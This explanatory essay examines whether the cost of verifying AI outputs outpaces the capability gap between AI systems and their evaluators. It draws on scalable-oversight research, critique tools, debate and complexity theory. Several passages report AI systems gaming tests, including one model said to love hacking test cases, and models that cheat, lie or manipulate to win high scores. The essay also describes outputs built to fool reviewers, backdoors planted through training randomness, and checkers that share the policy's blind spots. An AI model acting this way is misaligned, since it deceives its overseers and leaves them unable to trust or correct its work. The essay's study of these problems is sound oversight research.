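# Does the cost of verifying AI outputs grow faster than the capability gap between AI systems and their evaluators?

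## Verification cost, the capability gap and how the two can be compared

Verifying an AI system's output means finding out whether it is sound, for example whether a program does what its user asked for, a proof establishes its theorem, or a summary leaves out something important. Developers use these judgements to train AI systems and to decide whether to trust a finished system with real work. But the system may be better at the task than its evaluator, in which case the evaluator can miss flaws.

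Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, but they define the term differently. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The term therefore covers shortages of both human time and human ability, and a remedy for one may do little for the other.

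The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the AI system being judged. The evaluator is the judge, which may be a person, a weaker model, or a person using models and tools. The capability gap is how much better the policy is at the task than the evaluator is without help. Some researchers expect verification cost to rise steeply as this gap widens, because outputs get longer, require rarer expertise and depend on more linked claims. Others expect it to stay low, because evaluators can split up the work, use tools, or require outputs that a program can check.

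### How judgements enter training

The best-known form of human feedback works by comparison. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a human overseer who looks at two stretches of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function to many such choices, and the system then learns to earn a high reward. *Oversight*, a chapter of CeSIA's AI safety textbook, points out that people can only compare what they can evaluate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that if people check carelessly, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed. Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training does produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly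 cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. If he is right, training will have removed many of the mistakes that evaluators catch easily, so the flaws that reach them are not a random sample.

The obvious response is AI-assisted evaluation, which gives the evaluator a model to help with the task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered questions about a story under a time limit with help from an unreliable assistant. They could ask it for quotations and search the text to check that they were real, or ask for the best arguments for and against each answer. The instructions advised them to reset the assistant now and then, because once it had made a mistake, its later replies tended to be consistent with that mistake.

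A critique is a more specific kind of help. It is a statement, often written by a model, that points to a particular flaw. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader who would have missed the omission can confirm it by looking at the passage. For critiques to help in this way, checking the critique has to be easier than checking the answer. In their experiments, people with model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them.

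Recursive reward modeling applies this kind of assistance repeatedly. A reward model learns from a user's feedback how to score outputs, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using each generation of AI system to help the user judge the next. Its example is a system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to produce a training signal would take a great deal of time, so assistants that the user has already trained on simpler tasks summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. The scheme depends on the disputed claim that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. The list of simpler tasks must also be complete, because the new system may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. The paper leaves open whether small mistakes in one generation lead to larger ones in the next.

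### What verification cost measures

Verification cost is the expert time, computation and waiting time an evaluator needs to judge an output at fixed miss and false-alarm rates. The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs the evaluator accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the evaluator rejects.

A verification cost is informative only when reported with the miss rate (*m*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*), because anyone can approve outputs quickly without checking them. Accepting every output takes no time and raises no false alarms but misses every flaw, while rejecting every output also takes no time and misses no flaws but rejects all the sound outputs. An evaluator who accepts 70% of outputs at random will miss 70% of the flawed ones and reject 30% of the sound ones. In general, an evaluator can achieve any pair of rates with *m* + *f* = 1 without examining the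 outputs. Getting the sum below 1 requires checking them, and the minimum cost can only rise or stay level as either rate falls.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that reduce their hours per application, and that the patents they grant are less valid on average. The cost per application appears to fall, but error rates are not held fixed. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless".

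Tools for checking face the same trade-off. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, and in OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4’s mistakes with GPT-4* a search procedure sets how aggressively the model looks for problems, at the price of more imaginary ones. For OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted the reviewer's comments to maximise

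P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The middle term is easy to forget. A person has to check every comment the tool makes, so verification takes more than the tool's running time.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the least cost at given error rates for a related problem, in which a company wants to know whether the share of bad items in a large batch is at one level or at a higher one. A human check reveals the truth about an item, and an AI check gives a cheaper, noisier report. The paper derives a lower bound on the cost of any valid procedure, then gives a procedure that approaches the bound as the permitted error rates go to zero. In its benchmark case, mixing the two kinds of check cut the cost by up to 39% compared with the cheaper of using people alone or AI alone, and the largest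 savings came as the error requirements tightened. But the result applies to batches, so a company could learn that 3% of its programs are faulty without learning whether a particular program is one of them. The result also assumes that a person can find the truth about an item at a known price, which a widening capability gap puts in doubt.

### Why "faster than the gap" needs a scale

Hours are a natural unit for verification cost, but capability has no such unit, so the question of whether cost grows faster than the capability gap is ambiguous. Suppose that judging three successive models takes 2, 4 and 8 hours. If one researcher rates the models 1, 2 and 3 for capability, verification time grows exponentially with capability. If another rates them 2, 4 and 8, it grows linearly. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and nothing about the models determines which scale is right.

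Researchers therefore choose a scale and state which one they used. Saunders and colleagues could not compare their five models directly, partly because the models had different training data. They instead used each model's prediction error on the fine-tuning data, measured in nats (units of information) per token (a fragment of text). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

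Even a well-chosen scale for the capability gap may not carry over from one task to another. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports how well one model's reaction to another model's answers separates right answers from wrong ones, and whether more capable checkers do this better. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, more capable checkers did better, and the correlation with the capability gap was 0.63. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the correlation was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and models of the same size from different developers did best. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed no significant trend either.

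The other option is to drop the scale and compare cost with a budget. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes oversight as a curve of quality against cost, where a developer must choose how much human labour to spend on each action the AI takes. That budget determines how subtle a flaw the evaluator can find. On this reading, "outpaces" means that the cost of judging an output at the required error rates grows faster than the resources available to the evaluator. Whether this happens is answerable, but the answer can differ between a rich laboratory and a volunteer software project facing the same policy.

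### Three regimes and a worked example

Verification cost and the evaluator's resources are easier to compare when both are measured in hours of unaided expert work. For example, an expert who has 2 hours to check an output and a tool that triples their speed has resources equal to 6 hours of unaided work.

The effort needed to verify an output may stay constant as the capability gap grows. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes the same few minutes whether a child or a supercomputer filled it in.

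Verification cost may also rise at the same rate as the evaluator's resources. If the work gets harder but the tools or staffing improve by the same factor, the expert's workload stays the same. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, treats this as the aim of scalable oversight, with people's ability to verify code growing as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

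If verification cost rises faster than resources, the evaluator must leave some outputs unchecked, accept more errors, or hold the policy back.

Suppose an expert needs 2 hours to judge one model's output and 6 hours to judge its successor's, at the same error rates. A critique tool that triples the expert's speed would cut the 6 hours to 2, but it would also cut the original 2 hours to 40 minutes. Verification time therefore still triples between the two models when the expert uses the tool for both. Whether the expert can keep up depends on how much the tool speeds up the work on a third model, whose output takes 18 hours to judge unaided.

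| Output under review | Expert alone | Tool stays at triple speed | Tool improves in step (1×, 3×, 9×) | Tool lags behind (1×, 2×, 4×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 h | 40 min | 2 h | 2 h |
| Successor | 6 h | 2 h | 2 h | 3 h |
| Third model | 18 h | 6 h | 2 h | 4 h 30 min |

The policy is the same in every column and only the aids differ, so a forecast about the policy alone is not enough to answer the question. The example also probably overstates how much time a tool would save in real work. If 1 of the successor's 6 hours goes on something the tool cannot speed up, such as finding out what the client wanted, triple speed on the other 5 hours gives a total of 2 hours 40 minutes. Getting back to 2 hours would take a tool that makes those 5 hours of work five times as fast. If the fixed part grows to 3 hours for the third model, no tool can bring the total down to 2 hours. And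 if the expert with the tool misses 20% of flawed outputs where the expert alone missed 10%, part of the time saved comes from accepting a lower standard.

Aids may improve with the policy, since a developer can build both from the same model. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are one underlying model given two tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues expect their raw ability to rise together. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. They also found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them, so a model can detect some flaws that it doesn't explain to the evaluator. But a checker built from the same model as the policy may fail in the same places, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the checking then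 gives false confidence. The expert in the example would still record 2 hours, but the miss rate would have gone up without anyone noticing.

### Cost per output, total cost and outputs out of reach

The cost discussed so far is that of verifying one output. A developer or a patent office has to verify all of them, so the total cost can rise sharply even if the cost per output stays the same. If each output takes 2 hours to verify, a model that produces 100 outputs a month requires 200 hours of review, and a successor that produces 500 requires 1,000. Bodkin and colleagues expect that in AI research, the volume of output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a company that is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction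 that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

Naito expresses the condition for proper review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. If the load *V* × *L* grows by a fraction *g* every year, and capacity is fixed at *s* times the initial load, the load overtakes capacity after ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*) years. A one-off improvement raises *s*, but the time until overload grows only with the logarithm of *s*. With load growing at 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years, and the critique tool that triples an expert's speed delays it by about 4.2. If the load doubles every year, the tool delays it by about a year and seven months. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the growth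 rates are assumptions. But as long as the load keeps growing at a steady rate, a bounded speed-up only postpones the overload. Preventing it requires aids that keep improving or a limit on what enters review.

A better policy does not necessarily reduce the total number of flawed outputs that slip through, which is the number of outputs times the share that are flawed times the miss rate. At a miss rate of 20%, 2 flawed outputs slip through if there are 100 outputs and 10% are flawed, but 4 slip through if there are 500 outputs and 4% are flawed. An evaluator can also reduce the work by judging something other than the outputs. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) gives the opinion that people should judge the decisions and contracts against which machines check each change to a program, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. That makes *V* much smaller,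 but people then have to check that the contracts mean what they intended.

An evaluator could not judge some outputs even with unlimited time. The essay on quantitative oversight distinguishes "we can't afford to oversee it" from "we'd never be able to", and its author thinks that people make mistakes by confusing the two. For the first very powerful systems, which may not be much smarter than people, the author finds it implausible that a dangerous action would defeat an evaluator who could spend the whole project's budget on checking it, but very plausible that it would defeat one with a realistic budget for each action. The essay also distinguishes slow checking from late checking. A team may have enough reviewers to check every output, but the AI may still have to stop and wait for their answers.

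An output is out of an evaluator's reach when the miss rate stops falling at some level above the target, however many hours the evaluator spends. If an expert's miss rate on some class of outputs drops to 25% after ten hours and stays there, the verification cost is infinite for a target of 10% but at most ten hours for a target of 30%. What the evaluator needs beyond more time depends on why the miss rate plateaus. Leike and colleagues list machine code and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem among the things that people struggle to evaluate. More hours of reading will probably help with the machine code, but they will not reveal what the gene does in ten years' time, which takes an experiment or a long wait to find out. A study that gives people a single time limit cannot distinguish slow verification from impossible verification, since someone who fails after fifteen minutes might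 have succeeded after three hours or never. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure miss rates on the same kind of output at several time limits.

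## Arguments for and against cheap verification

People who expect verification to stay cheap usually start from the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This could be true even if the cost of verification climbs steeply as the capability gap widens, because the claim only compares the two costs at one moment. But most of the argument has been about this claim, and people's forecasts of the cost tend to depend on how widely they think it holds.

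### The intuition from computer science

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example. Someone multiplies two 1000-digit prime numbers and asks a friend to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but if the friend proposes two numbers, a computer can multiply them and check the answer in a split second.

Computer scientists call the class of problems with this property NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a program can check quickly. In symbols, there is a checking program *V* such that for every instance *x*,

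the answer to *x* is yes ⇔ *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts for some certificate *w*,

where the length of *w* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*. For factoring, the question might be whether a number has a divisor between 2 and some limit, and the certificate is the divisor. P is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, although nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some answers are quick to check and slow to find.

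John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so appealing to it shows only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. He offers the halting problem as a counterexample, where verifying is harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

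Paul Christiano replies that a person who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to accept every program that does. If he receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can ask for one that more clearly halts. Likewise, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that might be barely taller, can ask for a bigger pile instead of measuring more precisely.

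Sending work back raises the false-alarm rate, because some of the rejected work is sound. Suppose a share *q* of a policy's sound outputs are plain enough to check. If the attempts are independent, requesters will go through an average of 1/*q* sound outputs to find one they can accept, which is 2 if half are plain and 20 if only 5% are. Christiano's reply therefore depends on more capable policies still being able to do the work in a plain form. It would fail if the plain versions were much worse than the opaque ones, or if there weren't any.

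Christiano also relies on the difference between finding a flaw and ruling flaws out. The claim that a program has a security hole is like a "yes" answer to a problem in NP, because an input that triggers the hole proves it. The claim that a program has no security holes covers every possible input and usually has no such short proof. So even people who can't tell whether software is secure can generally confirm a correct vulnerability report, and AI systems can write the reports. However, confirming and fixing the reported bugs doesn't establish that no others remain.

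Christiano has said he would change his mind if he saw software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone points it out. He looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking C programs that do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they were shown it. Wentworth answers that people wouldn't notice the counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. But in software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack. A collection of working attacks whose explanations competent programmers can't follow would count heavily against Christiano's view. The contest entries are a mild test of it, since people wrote them and the capability gap was small.

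### Whether the claim holds for research

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, extends the claim well beyond formal problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies judge their employees in much less time than the employees spend working, and Leike thinks that if these judgments didn't work at all, promotions and firings would be essentially random. He accepts that exceptions exist. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine, and low-quality nutritional supplements flood the market because buyers would need laboratory equipment to judge them.

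Leike's figures for research come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this "incredibly high" given the difference in effort, but if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepts. The reviews therefore carry some information, but not enough to settle most borderline cases. Even when the committees agree, they may both have missed the same flaw.

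Christiano gives similar reasons from everyday work. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth responds that reviewers find their job easy only because nobody expects them to catch everything. If missing an error meant a death sentence, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Much of this dispute is about what share of errors reviewers can acceptably miss. Twelve hours is enough for a review at the miss rate that conferences tolerate, but a developer who needs a much lower rate can't assume it would be enough.

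Even if the ratio held, review time could grow. If review always takes 1.2% of the time a person would need to do the work, then a policy whose output would take a person 10,000 hours to produce needs 120 hours of review. That is far less time than doing the work by hand, but ten times as long as reviewing a conference paper.

Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research and people to evaluate it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that if such research weren't easier to evaluate than to produce, anyone who had a good idea would struggle to communicate it, and everybody else would have to come up with it independently. This is a good argument that research is sometimes easier to judge than to do, but it concerns researchers who want their readers to understand them. In a 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that selecting for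 research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. Christiano thought it very unclear how serious this would be. He thinks good work is far easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, physics and computer science, that the difference is much smaller in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements, and that alignment is somewhere in between.

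Leike concedes that adversarial outputs may be much harder to evaluate. If reviewers suspect that code contains something dangerous, they can't run it to see what happens, and it may be easier to rewrite the code than to find the hidden flaw. His talk describes an experiment that would help settle this. Researchers take real answers from a model and have an AI system plant a subtle flaw in some of them. They show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI assistant. If assisted evaluators did worse as the system planting the flaws improved, that would count against Leike's view. An audience member pointed out that evaluators might notice that someone had altered the answer without understanding the flaw, so researchers also need harmless alterations for comparison.

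By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and he expects this to remain true for an automated researcher of roughly human ability. He also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with fuzzy standards and made little progress. His optimism therefore applies mainly while the capability gap is small, and he calls the problem unsolved for larger gaps.

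### Undetected flaws in everyday products

Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that verification fails all the time and that people rarely notice. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the flaws. When a screen is badly placed, for example, he adjusts his neck without thinking, and when it hurts later he has to work out why. He expects people who hand alignment research to AI systems to miss problems in the same way, because they don't know which properties of the work matter.

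Several readers disagreed. One replied that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that verification is easy, while Christiano claims only that it is easier than generation. By that standard, a refrigerator with flaws that its owner missed is a counterexample only if the owner could more easily have built a better one. Another said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight and a chair comfortable without knowing how to make either. A third said that anyone can find ways to improve any product with enough effort, so the question is how much effort it takes.

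These replies rebut the claim that checking is harder than making, but they don't show that checking is good enough. Wentworth argues that a single property can be decisive. If people's survival depends on an AI system not strategically deceiving them, and they can't verify that, being able to verify a hundred other things doesn't help. One reader responded that strategic deception takes many forms, that people can detect some of them, and that a developer who catches the simple forms can change the training.

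Wentworth considers his view very testable but costly to test. Experts could spend a fixed number of hours looking for flaws in each of a random sample of household goods, and the owners could then say which flaws they would have paid to avoid. If most of the goods had no such flaws, that would count against his view.

The refrigerator example also shows why NP has so little bearing on ordinary work. Wentworth can't write a program that accepts a refrigerator only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A reader added that this isn't a computational problem at all. The program lacks a specification of what to check, and faster computers don't provide one.

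### Length and complexity

The simplest reason to expect verification to require much more work is that more capable systems take on bigger jobs. If an evaluator checks each of *n* claims separately, the work grows in proportion to *n*. If any two claims might conflict, there are also *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so ten times as many claims means about a hundred times as many pairs. The number of cases can grow even faster in programs, where each independent yes-or-no branch doubles the number of paths through the code. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* argues that tools help, but that ensuring correctness still takes significant effort because of the nature of computation.

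Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. At four minutes per statement, checking a report with 300 statements would take 20 hours.

One reply is that the work can be split. Ten people could check 30 statements each and finish in two hours, although the work would still total 20 hours. Checking only a sample reduces that total. If 15 of the 300 statements are false, a random sample of 30 has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them, which may be enough to reject the report. But if only one statement is false, the chance is 10%, so sampling can catch careless work with less checking but will usually miss a single planted error.

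The policy could also supply statements about its code for a checking tool to test. This would leave the harder task to the policy, since finding true statements about a program is commonly believed to be harder than checking them. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes that belief precise. Cousot and colleagues also prove that both finding and checking are subject to a version of Rice's theorem, a general limit on what programs can determine about other programs, so the tool can't succeed in every case.

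The argument from length would be wrong if the expert hours needed to keep error rates fixed grew more slowly than the length of the outputs. Splitting outputs into parts would be a poor answer to that argument if people who checked the parts missed many flaws that people who checked the whole caught.

### The years it takes to become an expert

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. He found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. People who judge advanced work also have to learn more. If a competent evaluator needs ten years of training, a developer whose model improves every few months can't train new evaluators in time and has to compete for the existing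 ones. When an output combines several fields, there may be nobody who can judge all of it.

Leike gives an example from machine learning. Someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. An evaluator who doesn't know this will miss the flaw when reading the training code, and more reading may not help.

The best reply here is that evaluators can use tools. An evaluator who would never have thought of the randomness may be able to follow an assistant's explanation of the trick in an afternoon. In Leike's version, a model identifies the line of code and an input that makes it fail, and the person only has to confirm the failure. People already do something similar when they run companies full of specialists. Another member of the audience said that he copes with physicists he doesn't understand by getting two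 of them to argue, which is the idea behind AI debate.

This reply holds only if people without the training can tell a correct explanation from a plausible false one. Researchers can test that by giving specialists and assisted non-specialists the same mixture of true and false reports of flaws. They use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for experiments of this kind. If the two groups had similar error rates after spending similar amounts of time, the years of training would matter much less than Jones suggests. If the non-specialists accepted the false reports as readily as the true ones, the tools would only be making them more confident.

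### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that experts use but can't fully write down. It makes verification expensive because nobody can put it in a checklist, a test or a set of instructions for a model, so a new evaluator must learn it through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it.

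Physicists in Moscow measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the result. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins attributes part of the delay to skills that people could not learn from the published papers.

An AI system may have something similar. Leike imagines a model that writes code relying on its "intuition" that some number is prime, without being able to give evidence. The intuition may be reliable, but the evaluator can't distinguish that case from one in which the model is sneaking in a bug. Leike would reject the code in both cases, leaving people with code that might be much less efficient. Demanding a simpler output therefore keeps verification easy but can make the output worse. He doesn't know how often this would happen, and in 2022 his team had struggled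 to find a clear example in the models of the time.

A second way to avoid assessing a judgement directly is to test its results. For research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, Leike suggested in 2026 that models could try many ideas, including ones that better taste would rule out, and then replicate the most interesting findings many times. This works where experiments are quick. It wouldn't have helped much with the sapphire, because the experiment itself required the skill.

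If novices with a written guide could match experts' verdicts on outputs that neither group had seen, that would show that the experts' knowledge isn't tacit, or at least that checking doesn't depend on the tacit part. A guide that worked on old outputs but failed on those of each new model would be evidence that checking does depend on tacit knowledge.

### Interdependence

People can check the parts of some outputs one by one without learning much about the whole. Wentworth describes a company in which 100 workers each build one part of a product that fails if any part is wrong. The company can't afford repeated trials. When the product fails at launch, the worker who built a backup connector still doesn't know whether he did his job correctly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project.

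Even if faults are independent and each part is right with probability 0.99, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To get a 90% chance that the whole product works, the company needs an error rate of about 1 in 950 for each part. Checks that are good enough for a single part are then far too weak for the whole product, and they also miss faults that arise only when two correct parts interact.

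A reader of *Alignment is not solved* thinks that automated research will be hard to verify. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. Evaluators can't check each of these separately, and it isn't practical to double-check everything. A second opinion from a closely related model also adds less than one from another research group would.

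Engineers usually respond by requiring a checkable format, in which every part comes with a precise statement of what it needs and guarantees. If each part meets its statement, and the statements together imply that the whole works, then local checks are enough. Formal proofs have this form. For ordinary software, Wentworth objects that expressing what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often doesn't know precisely what he wants. Another approach is to run quick trials of the whole product. Wei points out that any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram is working, although it took engineers years to build. But a layperson won't discover by clicking around that the site leaks passwords.

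Records of past failures could show how much interdependence matters. If nearly all the failures came from faults that someone could have found by checking one part against its own description, local checks would be more useful than Wentworth's example suggests. If most came from combinations of parts that each passed their own checks, splitting the work would save little effort.

### Human time per output

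Most of these replies require hours of someone's work. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris argues that for early powerful systems, the time required will usually matter more than any limit on what people can understand. Someone reviewing an AI's change to a program needs to know what the change is for and how the surrounding code works. They have to judge how good the change is, but they don't need to know the best possible solution.

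He compares such reviewers to researchers who write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The researchers can succeed, but each jailbreak takes a while to write, so they can't change a model and find out the same day whether it has become safer.

Shlegeris raises the possibility that larger models learn from fewer examples. If so, a developer with 1,000 expert hours could replace 10,000 six-minute judgements with 50 judgements of 20 hours each. That would help with training but not after release, when every output that people want to rely on needs its own judgement. Monperrus describes this pressure in academic publishing, where AI systems generate a full paper in minutes and each submission takes up hours of reviewers' time. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he wants AI-generated papers to be verified automatically.

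If miss rates for many important outputs levelled off well above the target no matter how long evaluators spent checking, that would count against Shlegeris's view.

### Tasks that are easy to verify

In 2025 Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy, both AI researchers, connected how easy outputs are to check with how fast AI systems improve. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), asks whether an AI system can practise a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and be rewarded automatically for each one. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* supports this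 focus but warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests. Whether this saves time depends on how often they reuse what they prepared. Suppose that reading a program carefully takes two hours, while writing thorough tests takes 100 hours and each program then needs one minute of attention. Over 1,000 attempts at the same task, the tests reduce the average time to seven minutes per program, but for a single program they raise it to more than 100 hours. Preparation is therefore much more useful for training, which involves huge numbers of attempts at the same tasks, than for one-off work.

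If the law holds, the capability gap will widen fastest on tasks that are easy to check, where verification cost may hardly rise. People will increasingly be left to judge work that was hard to check from the start. The average cost of verification across all tasks could then fall while the cost of the judgements people still have to make rises.

Checks that take little effort can also lose their value once models train against them. Leike says that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early product of heavy reinforcement learning, "loves hacking test cases", meaning it gets code past the tests without doing what the user wanted. Such tests lack Wei's fourth property because their results no longer track quality, but a developer may only discover this after training a model that exploits them.

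Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties. The word "solvable" makes this hard to refute, because anyone can call a problem unsolvable if AI fails to solve it. A fairer test would compare how fast models improve on two sets of tasks that people find equally difficult, one easy to check automatically and the other not. If models improved equally fast on both, the law would be wrong, and the capability gap would be widening just as quickly on work that is hard to verify.

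## What complexity theory says about a weak judge and strong provers

An evaluator can question the system that produced an output, or use a second system to challenge the output. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have proved theorems about how much a weak judge gains from such exchanges. The theorems give exact conditions under which verification still takes little computation, and some also identify cases where that is impossible.

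### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful prover that may lie and a weak verifier that can choose its questions at random. In AI evaluation, the policy is the prover and the evaluator is the verifier. A good protocol has two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and a failure of this property is a false alarm. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. When the verifier does accept a false claim, the error is called a miss.

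A standard illustration involves a colour-blind person with two balls that look identical to them. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls behind their back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend always answers correctly. If the colours are the same, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. So ten easy questions give the person good evidence about something they can't see. The number of questions needed depends on what chance of being fooled the person will tolerate, and it doesn't rise if the friend has sharper eyesight.

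In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that conversations with a single prover can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. A yes-or-no question is in PSPACE if a program can answer it using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The program has no time limit, and it may run for exponentially many steps because it can reuse its memory. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Trying the lines of play one at a time takes little memory, but the number of lines is enormous. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

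Shamir's theorem requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the intuition behind a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for all such computations. If an output depends on many of the oracle's answers, and one wrong answer would change it, the verifier has to check every answer. Debate adds a second prover to try to get around this.

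### Debate and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess the passport service but never hears about the beaches or the weather, because neither debater thought those points would change the verdict.

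To see how much such a game can settle, replace the person with a fast program *H* that reads the question *q* and the statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins. With best play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

This formula is true when Alice can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that *H* rules for her however Bob plays. With only one statement, this is the definition of NP. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

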